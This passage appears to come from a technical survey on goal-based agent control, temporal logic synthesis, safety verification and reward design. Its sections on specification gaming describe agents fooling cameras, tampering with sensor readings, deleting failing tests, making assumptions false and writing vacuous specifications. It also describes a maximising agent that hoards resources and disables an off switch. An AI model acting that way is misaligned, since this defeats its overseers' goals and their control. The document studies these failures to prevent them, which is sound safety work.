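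Maris and colleagues summarise how hard each level is to check. Algorithms can check strong and dynamic controllability in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the network. Weak controllability is the hardest to check, even though it gives the agent the most information. Each combination of durations may need a different timetable, and every uncertain duration doubles the number of combinations of shortest and longest values. They also analysed how hard it is to find repairs like the manager's. Finding some set of tighter limits is easy, but finding a repair that changes as few durations as possible is NP-complete for the strong and dynamic levels, so no known method is fast in every case.

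### Conflicts among three or more goals

Three goals can conflict even if every pair of them is compatible. Suppose 30 watts are spare and three instruments each need 12 watts during the same interval. Any two need 24 watts, but all three need 36. Similarly, after the heater failure, the agent can meet any two of three limits but not all three. The heater can restart only after 5,910 seconds, the transmitter needs 100 seconds to warm up, and transmission must start at 6,000 seconds. The agent could warm the transmitter fully and transmit on time if the heater had failed earlier. With the actual failure time, it could warm the transmitter fully if the transmission could wait, or transmit on time if warming took only a minute.

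Checking goals in pairs is enough to find any conflict when the goals are ranges on one variable, such as temperature, and are merged by intersection. The two ends of the merged range come from at most two goals, so if the range is empty, those two goals already conflict. Checking pairs can still miss conflicts over power, memory or time.

A *minimal conflict* is a set of requirements that an agent cannot meet together, but could meet if any one of them were removed. In a simple temporal network, a negative cycle that visits no timepoint twice is a minimal conflict, because removing any one of its arrows leaves a path with no cycle. An algorithm that finds such a cycle therefore also identifies a small set of limits that conflict. A large network may contain several minimal conflicts, and a repair has to break all of them.

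*Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* (Yu, Williams and colleagues, 2017) presents software that uses such conflicts to propose changes to a request. In its main example, a scientist has an underwater robot for three hours and wants it to survey one of two asphalt mounds, scan one of three methane seeps and return to the ship. The preferred sites are mound B, worth 100 points, and seep Y, worth 80. Even with the shortest permitted times, the robot needs 30 minutes to reach B, 45 to survey it, 21 to reach Y, 65 to scan it and 30 to return. The total is 191 minutes against a limit of 180, which gives a negative cycle of −11.

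The scientist has marked the survey times and the mission length as open to change, and has assigned a penalty to each change. Cutting a minute from the survey of B adds 1 point, and extending the mission by x minutes adds 0.1x² points. The way to find 11 minutes with the smallest penalty is to extend the mission by 5 minutes and cut the survey by 6. Each of the first 5 minutes of extension adds less than the 1 point for cutting a minute from the survey, and each minute after that adds more. The scientist can reject a proposal and add a requirement, which leads to a new proposal.

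| Requirement the scientist adds | Best remaining proposal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | B and Y, with 5 more minutes of mission and the survey of B cut from 45 minutes to 39 | 171.5 |
| The mission must not run longer | B and X, with the survey of B cut to 42.5 minutes and the scan of X from 60 to 57.5 | 169.25 |
| The survey of B must last at least 44 minutes | B and Y, with the survey of B cut to 44 minutes and the scan of Y from 65 to 55 | 169 |

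The software stores each conflict it finds, and every later candidate must resolve it by choosing a different site or loosening one of the limits involved. The software explores candidates in order of their best possible score, so the first one to pass the consistency check is the best available. Yu and colleagues report that the software ran 10 to 100 times faster than leading numerical solvers.

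They ran the same kind of analysis with uncertain travel times. The mission to mound B and seep X can be done in 185 minutes if every journey takes its shortest time. If the robot adjusts its departures as it goes, 214 minutes is enough for any permitted travel times. A fixed timetable would not work with the original survey times, because the robot may reach B at any moment in a 20-minute window, but the survey's length may vary by only 15 minutes, from 45 to 60. The software therefore proposes cutting the minimum survey to 40 minutes, and the mission then needs 209 minutes.

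The limit on risk can also be adjustable. In another version, a seep becomes active at an uncertain time, and the scientist accepts at most a 5% chance of breaking any limit. The software first proposes extending the mission from 3 hours to 4 hours and 26 minutes. When the scientist caps the mission at 4 hours, the software proposes accepting a risk of 20.85%. When the scientist rejects that, the software proposes shortening the scan from 50 minutes to 24.

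These proposals depend on someone having correctly marked which limits may change. A ten-second delay would resolve the heater conflict by changing what the operator wants. Cutting the warm-up minimum to 90 seconds would also resolve it, but only in the model, because the transmitter would not warm up any faster. The scientist's repeated rejections show that the initial costs did not capture everything the scientist wanted, which is why the software prompts the scientist again.

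### Satisfiable and realizable formulas

Temporal logic has a distinction much like the one between consistency and controllability. A formula is *satisfiable* if some sequence of states makes it true, and *realizable* if the agent has a strategy that makes it true whatever its environment does. The travel rule from earlier, ¬bookTravel U budgetApproved, is satisfiable because the finance department might approve the budget. But it is not realizable by an agent with no control over finance, because the department might never approve it. With the weaker "until", the rule becomes realizable because the agent can comply by never booking.

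*Synthesis* is the task of computing such a strategy from the formula, or showing that none exists. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that for standard temporal logic without clocks, the worst-case time for synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. An example of such growth is the function 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. Adding exact clock times can make the problem undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

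Engineers therefore often restrict the formulas they use. One popular fragment, GR(1), allows rules about the starting state, about each step, and about conditions that must hold again and again. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that synthesis for this fragment takes time polynomial in the number of possible states. That number doubles with each added yes-or-no variable, so large models still require a lot of computation.

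The writer of an unrealizable specification needs to know which requirements are responsible. An *unrealizable core* is a set of requirements for which no strategy exists, although one would exist if any one requirement were removed. Suppose the assistant must not book before approval, must eventually book travel, and must send a weekly report. The first two requirements form a core because the assistant can meet either one alone, by never booking or by booking at once, but cannot meet both if finance withholds approval. The weekly report is not part of the conflict. A simple way to find a core is to remove one requirement at a time, repeat the check, and leave the requirement out if the rest is still unrealizable.

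Some tools also produce a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to keep the agent from meeting its goal whatever the agent does. In this example, finance never approves the budget, which suggests two repairs. The writer could require a booking only if finance approves the budget, or add an assumption that finance will eventually approve it. With the second repair, however, an agent able to block approval could satisfy the formula by making the assumption false.

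### Searching a goal network for unsafe states

A goal network with tactics and failure responses already contains a strategy, so engineers can ask whether that strategy ever leads somewhere dangerous. Braman, Murray and Wagner, in *Safety Verification of a Fault Tolerant Reconfigurable Autonomous Goal-Based Robotic Control System*, answer this by turning the network into a *hybrid automaton*. This is a model with a set of modes, rules for switching between them, and equations for how quantities such as position change within each mode. Their paper extends an earlier and less capable procedure by Braman, Murray and Michel Ingham. In outline, the conversion works like this:

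1. Put the timepoints in a fixed order, and group the goals that are active between each pair of neighbouring timepoints.
2. In each group, find every set of goals that can run at the same time. Goals from competing tactics for the same parent goal cannot. Each set becomes a mode.
3. Merge goals on the same variable within each mode, and delete the mode if they cannot be merged.
4. Add switches between modes for goals that finish and goals that fail, including a switch to the protective safe mode.
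5. Build separate automata for variables that the agent does not control, such as the health of a sensor.

Engineers then list the unsafe states, and a *model checker*, a program that explores every state the automata can reach, looks for a path to one of them. *Automatic Conversion Method for the Safety Verification of Goal-Based Control Systems*, a chapter of a Caltech dissertation, proves for a restricted class of networks that the automaton built from the goals has exactly the same possible executions as the network, so a path to an unsafe state in one also exists in the other.

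Braman and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that drives to a checkpoint and then to one of two sites. The preferred site lies along a narrow path and requires the robot's sensing to be in good health. The path to the other site is wider and requires only fair health. Unsafe states included driving the narrow path without good sensing and stopping in safe mode when the sensors were fine. Model checking showed that no rate of sensor decay led to any of these states.

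In most simulated runs where the GPS failed before the narrow path, the robot switched to the wider one as intended. In one run it switched too late, started the wrong goal and went into safe mode. This does not contradict the model checker's proof, because stopping with degraded sensors was not on the list of unsafe states. The proof showed that the robot would avoid the listed states, but not that it would reach either site.

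Larger examples in *Significant Goal Network Verification Examples*, another chapter of the dissertation, show the method finding real design errors. One is a proposed airship for Titan, Saturn's largest moon, where a message to Earth and back takes about 2.6 hours. The unsafe states were having less than 10% power, and flying low with poor visibility and an uncertain position. The network had two faults:

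- For one combination of conditions, which included low visibility and high position uncertainty, no tactic for controlling altitude applied.
- When power fell below 30%, the airship was meant to hold its position. In a strong wind with little sunlight, holding position could drain the battery below 10%.

The designers added the missing altitude tactic and another that lets the airship drift at its highest altitude when power and sunlight are both low. The revised network passed. Each fault occurred only when several conditions held at once, so a few test runs could easily have missed it.

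These checks take a lot of computation. The general model checker could not handle the Titan model, which had more than 2.5 million discrete states. A purpose-built program converted the network in about 15 minutes and checked it in about two. The general checker could handle a smaller rover example only after the researchers removed variables, which cut the model from over 200,000 states to 3,726. The conversion also requires a fixed order of timepoints and leaves out replanning based on forecasts of power or memory, so the proof does not cover some of the flexibility that makes goal networks attractive.

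### When the agent misjudges the state of the world

The model checker assumes that the agent knows the value of every state variable. In *Safety Verification of Fault Tolerant Goal-based Control Programs with Estimation Uncertainty*, Braman and Murray calculate how often a network that passes the check will still reach an unsafe state because an estimate is wrong.

The simplest example has one sensor whose health is either good or poor, which gives four combinations of actual and estimated health. The agent carries on if both are good and enters safe mode if both are poor. The two mismatches count as unsafe. At each time step, the actual health changes with known probabilities, and the estimate is wrong with a known probability. The chance of failure is the sum of the probabilities of every path that ends in a mismatch before the task finishes. The method assumes that the next actual value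 depends only on the current one, and that the chance of a wrong estimate depends only on the actual value.

For the airship, *Significant Goal Network Verification Examples* applied this to the danger of flying low while lost. The calculation took about 65 hours and gave an unsafe probability of 0.00915 per time step, with an error of ±0.005. The chapter describes the resulting failure probabilities as "fairly low", but they accumulate. Over n steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99085^n, which is about 9% for 10 steps and 60% for 100. The stated error alone means the 100-step figure could be between 34% and 76%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long a step lasts and how many steps the mission needs. A network can pass the safety check and still be likely to fail on a long mission with the assumed sensors.

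### What a step list can match

An engineer with the same hardware model can also check a command list by simulating it with the heater failing at each second in turn. Time limits between commands form a simple temporal network, as limits between goals do, and a model checker can search for unsafe states in a program made of commands.

The search is usually easier for a fixed list of commands because the list has only one order, whereas the airship's goal network produced more than 600 modes. *Automatic Conversion Method for the Safety Verification of Goal-Based Control Systems* acknowledges that engineers' methods for checking command sequences work poorly on goal networks, and that this kept goal networks out of real applications. But a fixed list also handles fewer faults. If engineers add branches until it covers as many faults as the goal network, they have to check those branches too.

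The declared form matters more for what the engineer has to supply. A simulation of the command list may show a transmitter at 5 °C when transmission begins, but this counts as a failure only if someone has written down that the transmitter must be warm. Engineers can keep such requirements in a separate document and test the list against them, as they do with flight rules, but then they are still declaring the goals, and the list and the document may become inconsistent.

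Software can detect that two commands in a list of commands clash, but the list does not show which of them may be moved. A goal network records each command's purpose and slack, so a solver can look for the smallest acceptable change that would make an impossible request possible.

Stated limits also let the agent repeat the check after the plan has started. *Real-Time Projection to Verify Plan Success During Execution* did this for a lunar rover driven by astronauts, forecasting whether the battery would stay above its safe level for the rest of the plan. A simulator on Earth could make the same forecast for a command list if someone gave it the battery limit and kept it updated on the rover's state.

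## How an agent can satisfy a goal and miss its purpose

A *history* is the sequence of states the world passes through while an agent works. A specification accepts some histories and rejects the rest. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) defines an agent's task this way, as a set of desirable histories. The histories a specification accepts are rarely the same as those its writer would accept. A specification is too strict if it rejects a history its writer would accept. For example, the travel rule fails an assistant for booking nothing when nobody approves the budget. Specification gaming is the opposite mismatch, in which the specification accepts a history its writer would reject.

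By this definition, an agent can game a goal by accident. The risk depends on how many bad histories the specification accepts and on how the agent chooses among the accepted ones. Tightening the goal rules out some bad histories but may not change how the agent chooses among those still accepted.

A formula also cannot distinguish some histories from each other. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) label each state with the statements that are true in it, and a formula depends only on those labels. If the only label is "no tests fail", a repaired program and a program whose tests the agent deleted get the same label. Adding the label "every original test still exists" separates them, but an agent could still rewrite a test so that it checks nothing.

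### The true state and the measured state

Some agents game a goal by making a measurement misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which misled the software scoring its performance. This behavior satisfies the goal "the image looks like a grasp" but not "the robot is holding the object." This is a reason to constrain the true state, such as the transmitter's temperature, instead of a sensor reading. In JPL's Mission Data System, goals constrain the temperature itself, and a separate estimator interprets the readings.

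However, an agent may be able to influence those readings. Suppose the transmitter's thermometer sits beside a camera that gives off heat. Running the camera could bring the reading to 15 °C while the transmitter stays at 5 °C. The JPL planner would not try this, because its tactics connect the temperature only to the heater. An agent that learns by trial and error might well find it, and might settle on it if the camera uses less power than the heater.

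Skalse and colleagues call corrupting the process that produces an agent's score *reward tampering*, for example through its sensors or memory. They point out that an objective could in principle forbid all tampering if the effects of tampering appear in the state. In the transmitter case, an engineer could add the thermometer's accuracy as a state variable and set a goal on it. But the software would have to estimate that accuracy from further measurements, which the agent might also influence. Eventually the engineer needs a measurement that the agent cannot affect, such as a reading from a second thermometer far from any device the agent controls. Keeping the estimator in a separate program is not enough if the agent can still change the estimator's inputs.

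A planner also relies on predictions of future states, which can be wrong without any tampering. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses agents that maximise a score according to a faulty world model. The model is exploitable if it ranks one *policy* (a rule for choosing actions in each situation) above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that if the agent can choose any policy, including policies that randomise, such a reversal always exists unless the model's ranking matches the true one exactly or one of the two rankings treats all policies as equal.

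Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for a single step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose each step earns a score between 0 and 1. Ruling out reversals in which one policy scores over a point higher than another in the model but over a point lower in reality requires a planning horizon of at most 1 + 1/√δ steps. The limit is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 when δ = 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold. Even if a constraint covers the right variable at every step, a long plan can satisfy it in the model and violate it in reality.

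### Bounded goals and the pursuit of certainty

An agent that maximises its chance of meeting a bounded goal, such as ten minutes of transmission, can always do a little more to raise that chance, because equipment can fail and no plan is certain to succeed. This is true even though the agent gets no reward for exceeding the goal.

Suppose the agent can prepare several transmitters, each with an independent 90% chance of working. With n transmitters, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1^n, which is 99% with two, 99.9% with three and 99.99% with four. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but it never falls to zero. Since the goal has no penalty for using more transmitters, the agent prepares as many as it can get, including any that other people need. For the same reason, it has reason to recheck endlessly. It could also have reason to disable an off switch, since somebody might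 use it before the ten minutes are over.

This argument applies only to agents that maximise, unlike the JPL planner, which stops at the first network that passes its tests. An engineer can also limit the excess by adding goals on power or the number of transmitters, but these goals protect only the resources the engineer thought to list.

A more general reply is *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. An agent that needs only a 98% chance of success can stop at two transmitters, but fifty transmitters also meet the threshold. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, objects to satisficing because an agent told to achieve at least a certain amount may still achieve as much as possible.

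*Quantilizers* deal with this by ranking the actions in some base distribution by expected return and picking randomly from the top few percent (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*). The base distribution might be the plans that human operators usually write. If the agent picks from the top 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If operators would write a plan with fifty transmitters once in a million times, the agent would choose it at most once in 100,000. The protection depends on how rare bad plans are in the base distribution, and it weakens as the agent becomes more selective.

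### Aiming for a range

Dima and colleagues propose a different design, developed within SatisfIA. The user gives the agent an *aspiration*, a range or set of acceptable values for the expected result, with both a lower and an upper limit. For example, the aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The agent then keeps its target achievable at every step.

SatisfIA illustrates the simplest version with a shopping trip. An agent at home can walk to a market, take public transport that gets there in time with a probability of 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Its aspiration is an expected total of 2.5 apples. The calculation runs as follows:

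1. Working backwards, the agent finds the range of expected totals that each choice allows. The range is 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and exactly 0 for staying at home.
2. The range for public transport includes 2.5, so the agent can take it.
3. Since 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the agent's new target at the market lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75.
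4. The agent buys one pack with a probability of 3/4 and two packs with a probability of 1/4, for an expected 3.75 apples. Multiplying by the 2/3 chance of arriving in time gives 2.5.

It could instead walk with a probability of 5/6, buy one pack, and otherwise stay at home. This also gives an expected 2.5 apples.

The guarantee follows from how the agent updates its target. If the initial aspiration is achievable and the world model is correct, every later target is achievable too, and the expected result meets the aspiration. Dima and colleagues prove this for several quantities at once, in finite environments where the agent can never return to an earlier state. The result resembles the feasibility checks on goal networks, but it covers chance events as well as time limits.

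The guarantee covers only the average. The agent that takes public transport comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, never 2.5. An average would be useless for a maintenance goal, since a transmitter at 5 °C half the time and 25 °C the other half averages 15 °C. For goals like this, the user can instead set a bound on the probability of an event, such as the temperature staying in range throughout. Dima and colleagues use "at least α" (with α below 1) for wanted events and "at most β" (with β above 0) for unwanted ones.

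Adding an upper limit could make the aspiration a success probability between 98% and 99.5%. The agent can meet it by preparing two transmitters, but not one or three. But it could also meet it by preparing one transmitter a tenth of the time and fifty otherwise, which gives a success probability of 99%. The SatisfIA researchers give a more drastic example, in which an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature correct.

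Many policies usually meet the aspiration, whereas a goal to maximise something typically leaves only one or a few. The aspiration therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the policies that meet it. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions close to a default policy and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. These criteria overlap with the impact measures covered in the next section. The researchers advise against minimising or maximising any such criterion, because that would bring back the original problem. They suggest using the criteria to weight a random choice instead, but did not test whether this prevents harm.

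SatisfIA also assumes that engineers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the world model. This excludes any agent that consists of a single trained neural network, including most language-model agents. Asking such an agent to aim for 99% does not give it the procedure that the proof depends on.

### Making the assumption false

A specification often needs assumptions about other people or machines, and these give the agent another way to game it. If A is the assumption and G is what the agent must guarantee, the specification is usually written as A → G, "if A, then G". This formula is true whenever A is false, so an agent can satisfy it by making A false. The travel assistant, for example, could block approval of the budget.

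Software that computes strategies from formulas does produce such solutions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze that has two rows of three cells. The robots can move between rows only in the middle column, and they cannot share a cell. The software controls one robot, which must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The software may assume that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners.

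The sensible strategy is to wait whenever the other robot is in the way, since it will eventually move on, but the synthesis tool slugs found a different one. When the other robot moves to the upper row, the controlled robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, which makes the assumption false and the formula true, although the controlled robot never reaches the upper left. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle column and blocks it there.

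This outcome follows from the standard definition of realizability. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022), which applies the GR(1) fragment of temporal logic to robots, defines a specification as realizable if the robot can either achieve its task or falsify the assumption about its environment.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call *non-conflictingness*, which says that the environment must always still have some way to fulfil its assumption. Parking in the other robot's corner violates this requirement, but waiting for that robot to pass does not. Their algorithm finds a strategy that satisfies both the formula and the new requirement, or shows that none exists. Its worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

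They also show that no set of accepted histories can express this requirement. Suppose the finance department never approves the budget and the assistant never books. The assistant did nothing wrong if the department was free to approve and chose not to, but it gamed the goal if it made approval impossible. Both cases can produce the same sequence of states, "not approved, not booked", because they differ in what else could have happened. Defining gaming by accepted histories therefore misses some cases in which the agent's strategy is at fault.

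An agent can also satisfy non-conflictingness and miss the goal's purpose, because non-conflictingness only requires that the environment *can* fulfil the assumption. For example, an assistant that moves the approval request to a folder nobody opens still meets the requirement, since approval remains possible, though very unlikely.

*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* takes a stricter approach. It treats an assumption as a set of environment strategies that make the assumption true whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot falsify it. In the maze, no such strategy exists because the controlled robot can always block a corner. The designer would have to write a weaker assumption, such as one that applies only while the corner is free.

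The same flaw appears when language models write specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications for existing programs and rewards them when a checker proves that the program meets the specification. A model can write "requires false", which makes the program's guarantees apply only under a condition that never holds, or "ensures true", which guarantees nothing. The checker accepts both, so an empty specification can score higher than a serious attempt that the checker could not prove. SpecRL gives zero reward for these annotations, for changing the program, and for inserting an assumption. Filtering out only the two phrases would not be enough, because a model could write an impossible condition less obviously, such as by requiring a number to be both positive and negative.

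### Turning a goal into a training reward

Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to collect more of a numerical reward. To train an agent on a temporal goal, engineers usually translate the goal into a reward. The histories that earn reward, or earn the most, may then differ from those that satisfy the original formula.

Most reinforcement learning uses *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and each step it takes multiplies that value by 0.99. A risky route has a 90% chance of reaching the goal in one step, and otherwise never reaches it. A careful route always reaches it, but takes 100 steps. The careful route is more likely to satisfy the formula "eventually reach the goal", but the risky route has a higher expected discounted reward, about 0.89 (0.9 × 0.99) compared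 with about 0.37 (0.99^100).

A discount factor of 0.999 would fix this case but not one in which the careful route takes 1,000 steps. Alur and colleagues prove that if the designer doesn't know the environment's probabilities, no discounted reward is guaranteed to have the same best policies as "eventually reach" or "always stay safe". This holds even for rewards that depend on everything the agent has done so far.

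Averaging rewards over an endless run avoids discounting but can lose information. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit has no effect on an infinite average, so under an ordinary reward, a car that visits once scores the same as one that never goes. The solution is a *reward machine*, which bases rewards on a small memory of past events. Here it records whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once, and gives 1 point per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that translating a goal into a reward machine works for every formula in standard temporal logic. However, the learning algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy only in the limit, not after any fixed amount of training.

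In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) explain why such a guarantee is often impossible. They describe two environments in which an agent has the same two actions. One action can lead to the goal and the other to a dead end, but the roles are swapped between the environments. Each action moves the agent with a small probability p and otherwise has no effect. Until the agent moves, it can only guess which environment it is in. With p = 0.001, 100 attempts give it less than a 10% chance of finding out. By their formula, being 90% sure of learning a good policy takes at least about 1,600 attempts, and with p = 0.000001 it takes at least about 1.6 million. Since p could be even smaller, no fixed number of attempts is always enough.

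They prove that a learner can have such a guarantee exactly when a known, finite number of steps settles whether the formula is true. This favours goals with an end time. If the goal is to keep the transmitter warm and sending from 6,000 to 6,600 seconds, the outcome is settled by 6,600 seconds, whereas no finite number of steps can confirm that the agent has met the goal "always keep the transmitter warm". A goal with an end time also avoids the discounting problem if the reward arrives only at the end, because the reward is then equally delayed in every successful run.

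Goals with no time limit are also fragile. Alur and colleagues show that if the estimated probabilities are off by even an arbitrarily small amount, the policy that looks best for "always stay safe" can turn out to fail every time in reality. For example, a slip with a one-in-a-million chance each second has only about a 0.06% chance of happening in 600 seconds, but it is certain to happen eventually if the agent runs forever.

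These results concern how well an agent can learn to satisfy a formula, so an agent with a guarantee may still learn to satisfy a badly written formula.

### Rewards for exceeding the goal

A reward that arrives only at the end gives the agent little information about how to improve. Many researchers therefore use *signal temporal logic*, a temporal logic for measured quantities. Its *robustness* score measures how strongly a history satisfies or violates a formula. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) gives the robustness of "y is greater than b" as y − b, which is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails.

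For the range 10–20 °C, robustness is the distance to the nearer limit, counted as negative outside the range. It is 5 at 15 °C, 1 at 11 °C and −5 at 25 °C. Rewarding an agent for robustness turns the bounded goal back into a quantity to maximise, so the agent tries to stay at exactly 15 °C, although the request treats every temperature in the range as equally good. The effect is worse for a goal with only one limit. If the goal is at least 4 watts of spare power, robustness is 1 at 5 watts and 26 at 30 watts, so the agent gains by switching off useful instruments.

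Robustness can also give too little reward. For "always", the score is that of the worst moment so far. If the temperature falls to 5 °C early on, nothing the agent does later can raise the score. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards improvements in robustness and reports that this reward can disappear in this way, leaving useful changes in the policy unrewarded. It adds further terms to the reward to address this.

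*Video2STL* (2026), which derives such formulas for training robots, instead scores short periods of recent behaviour. It also compresses each score to between −1 and 1 so that no single formula dominates. The compression reduces the agent's incentive to exceed a requirement by a wide margin, because extra margin adds less and less to the score. But the agent now trains on short-term goals, and it can score well on all of them without completing the full task.

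*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a reward machine to track the parts of the history that a timed formula depends on. Agents trained this way satisfied the formulas more often than agents trained on existing robustness rewards. The method brings the reward closer to the formula, but the formula may still fail to capture its author's purpose.

### When a substitute reward is safe

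Skalse and colleagues studied when an agent can safely optimise a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call a proxy *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Suppose a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the true order of two outcomes. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the person values twice as much.

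"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if an agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rates them all equally. This means that any useful simplification of the true reward is hackable when the agent's choice of policy is unrestricted.

A reward shaped like a bounded goal, which gives a fixed amount inside a range and nothing outside it, can favor a policy with lower true value. Suppose the true value of a transmission is 1 at 15 °C, 0.5 at 10.5 °C and 0.4 at 9.5 °C, and only the first two temperatures are inside the range. A policy that stays at 10.5 °C always gets the reward. One that ends up at 15 °C half the time and at 9.5 °C otherwise gets it only half the time, but its average true value is higher, at 0.7.

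When an agent chooses from a finite set of policies, as a planner with a fixed library of tactics roughly does, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor rates every policy equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needs, and shows that there is no matching guarantee for faulty world models. The theorem establishes only that such a proxy exists, and an engineer would need to know the true reward to check whether a particular goal is one.

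Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to find it, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the way people already do the task. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. Under this definition, keeping the transmitter at 10.5 °C would not count as hacking if the existing command sequence did no better. Deleting the failing tests would count if the programmers whom the coding agent replaced usually fixed the bug.

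## Effects on things the goals do not mention

A goal network protects only the variables that someone has set goals on. An agent can satisfy every goal and still ruin something that none of the goals mentions, and the checks for conflicts and feasibility will not reveal it. This happened even within a spacecraft, where engineers know every part, because JPL's planner could not account for electrical power.

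### The missing power margin

Elaboration adds goals only on variables that affect the one in the request. The heater and the transmitter both affect spare power, but the model has no arrow from spare power to the transmitter, so elaboration adds no goal on the transmitter.

Barrett and colleagues planned to add spare power as a fourth variable, with a standing goal of at least 4 watts. The propagation test compared each stretch of a timeline only with the stretch before it, and they planned to extend it to cover what the heater and transmitter were doing at the same time.

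In the transmitter case, the heater draws 10 watts and the transmitter 25, which leaves 5 watts to spare during transmission, one more than the test requires. If the heater drew 12 watts, only 3 would be left, so the test would fail and the planner would backtrack before the spacecraft did anything. For this check to work, the scheduler has to place the goals on the heater and transmitter before it calculates spare power, so it would visit the variables in the order of the model's arrows.

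All this was future work in 2004, when Barrett and colleagues listed it among the most pressing needs for the Mars rover that the software was meant to control.

A breach during execution is harder to handle. Suppose spare power falls to 2 watts during the transmission. The monitor on the 4-watt goal detects the problem, but the software cannot determine which request to delay or remove. Unlike a heater goal, the power goal supports no request, and nothing in the network links it to the goals that use power. Barrett and colleagues judged that the easiest and safest response was to remove every request and enter safe mode, though they noted that others were possible.

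### Three defaults for unlisted things

Engineers can eventually add a missing variable to a spacecraft's model. A household robot faces far more things that nobody thought to list. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, mention a housekeeping agent that might leave a door open and let the cat escape. Suppose a person asks such a robot to have the kitchen floor clean by noon, and it can reach the kitchen in four ways:

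| Route | Minutes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the hall rug | 2 | The rug gets dirty |
| Through the living room | 5 | A door stays open and the cat gets out |
| Through the study | 6 | The robot moves a box |
| Around the outside of the house | 12 | Nothing |

If unlisted things are *free* to change, the robot will cross the rug even to save one second, because nothing in the request gives a clean rug any value. The JPL software makes this default less risky because each controller takes a prudent action when its variable is unconstrained. This works for a transmitter but not for things without controllers, such as rugs and cats.

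If the robot must *freeze* unlisted things, it goes around the outside and takes 12 minutes. Someone has to exempt the robot's own position and battery, or it could not move at all. If the garden gate is locked, no route remains and the request is infeasible, even if the person would gladly have let the robot move the box. Some tasks also require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an omelette, which an agent cannot make without breaking eggs.

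Freezing also causes problems when other people or animals change things. The state goal "the cat stays in the living room until noon" restricts where the cat is, regardless of who moves it. If the person opens the door for the cat, the robot has to stop either the person or the cat. The person wants the robot not to *cause* such changes, and judging that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the robot.

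If the robot asks, it may learn that it can move the box but must not dirty the rug, and it then arrives in 6 minutes. Asking takes the person's time, and could take a lot of it in a house with hundreds of objects.

### Putting a price on change

Researchers have tried to relax the freezing default by penalising changes instead of forbidding them. Such a penalty is called an *impact measure*. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d(s, s′), where s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them and β sets the penalty's weight. A high enough reward for the omelette can then outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

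Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many options the agent has destroyed:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, which assumes a predictable world, R is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it cannot.

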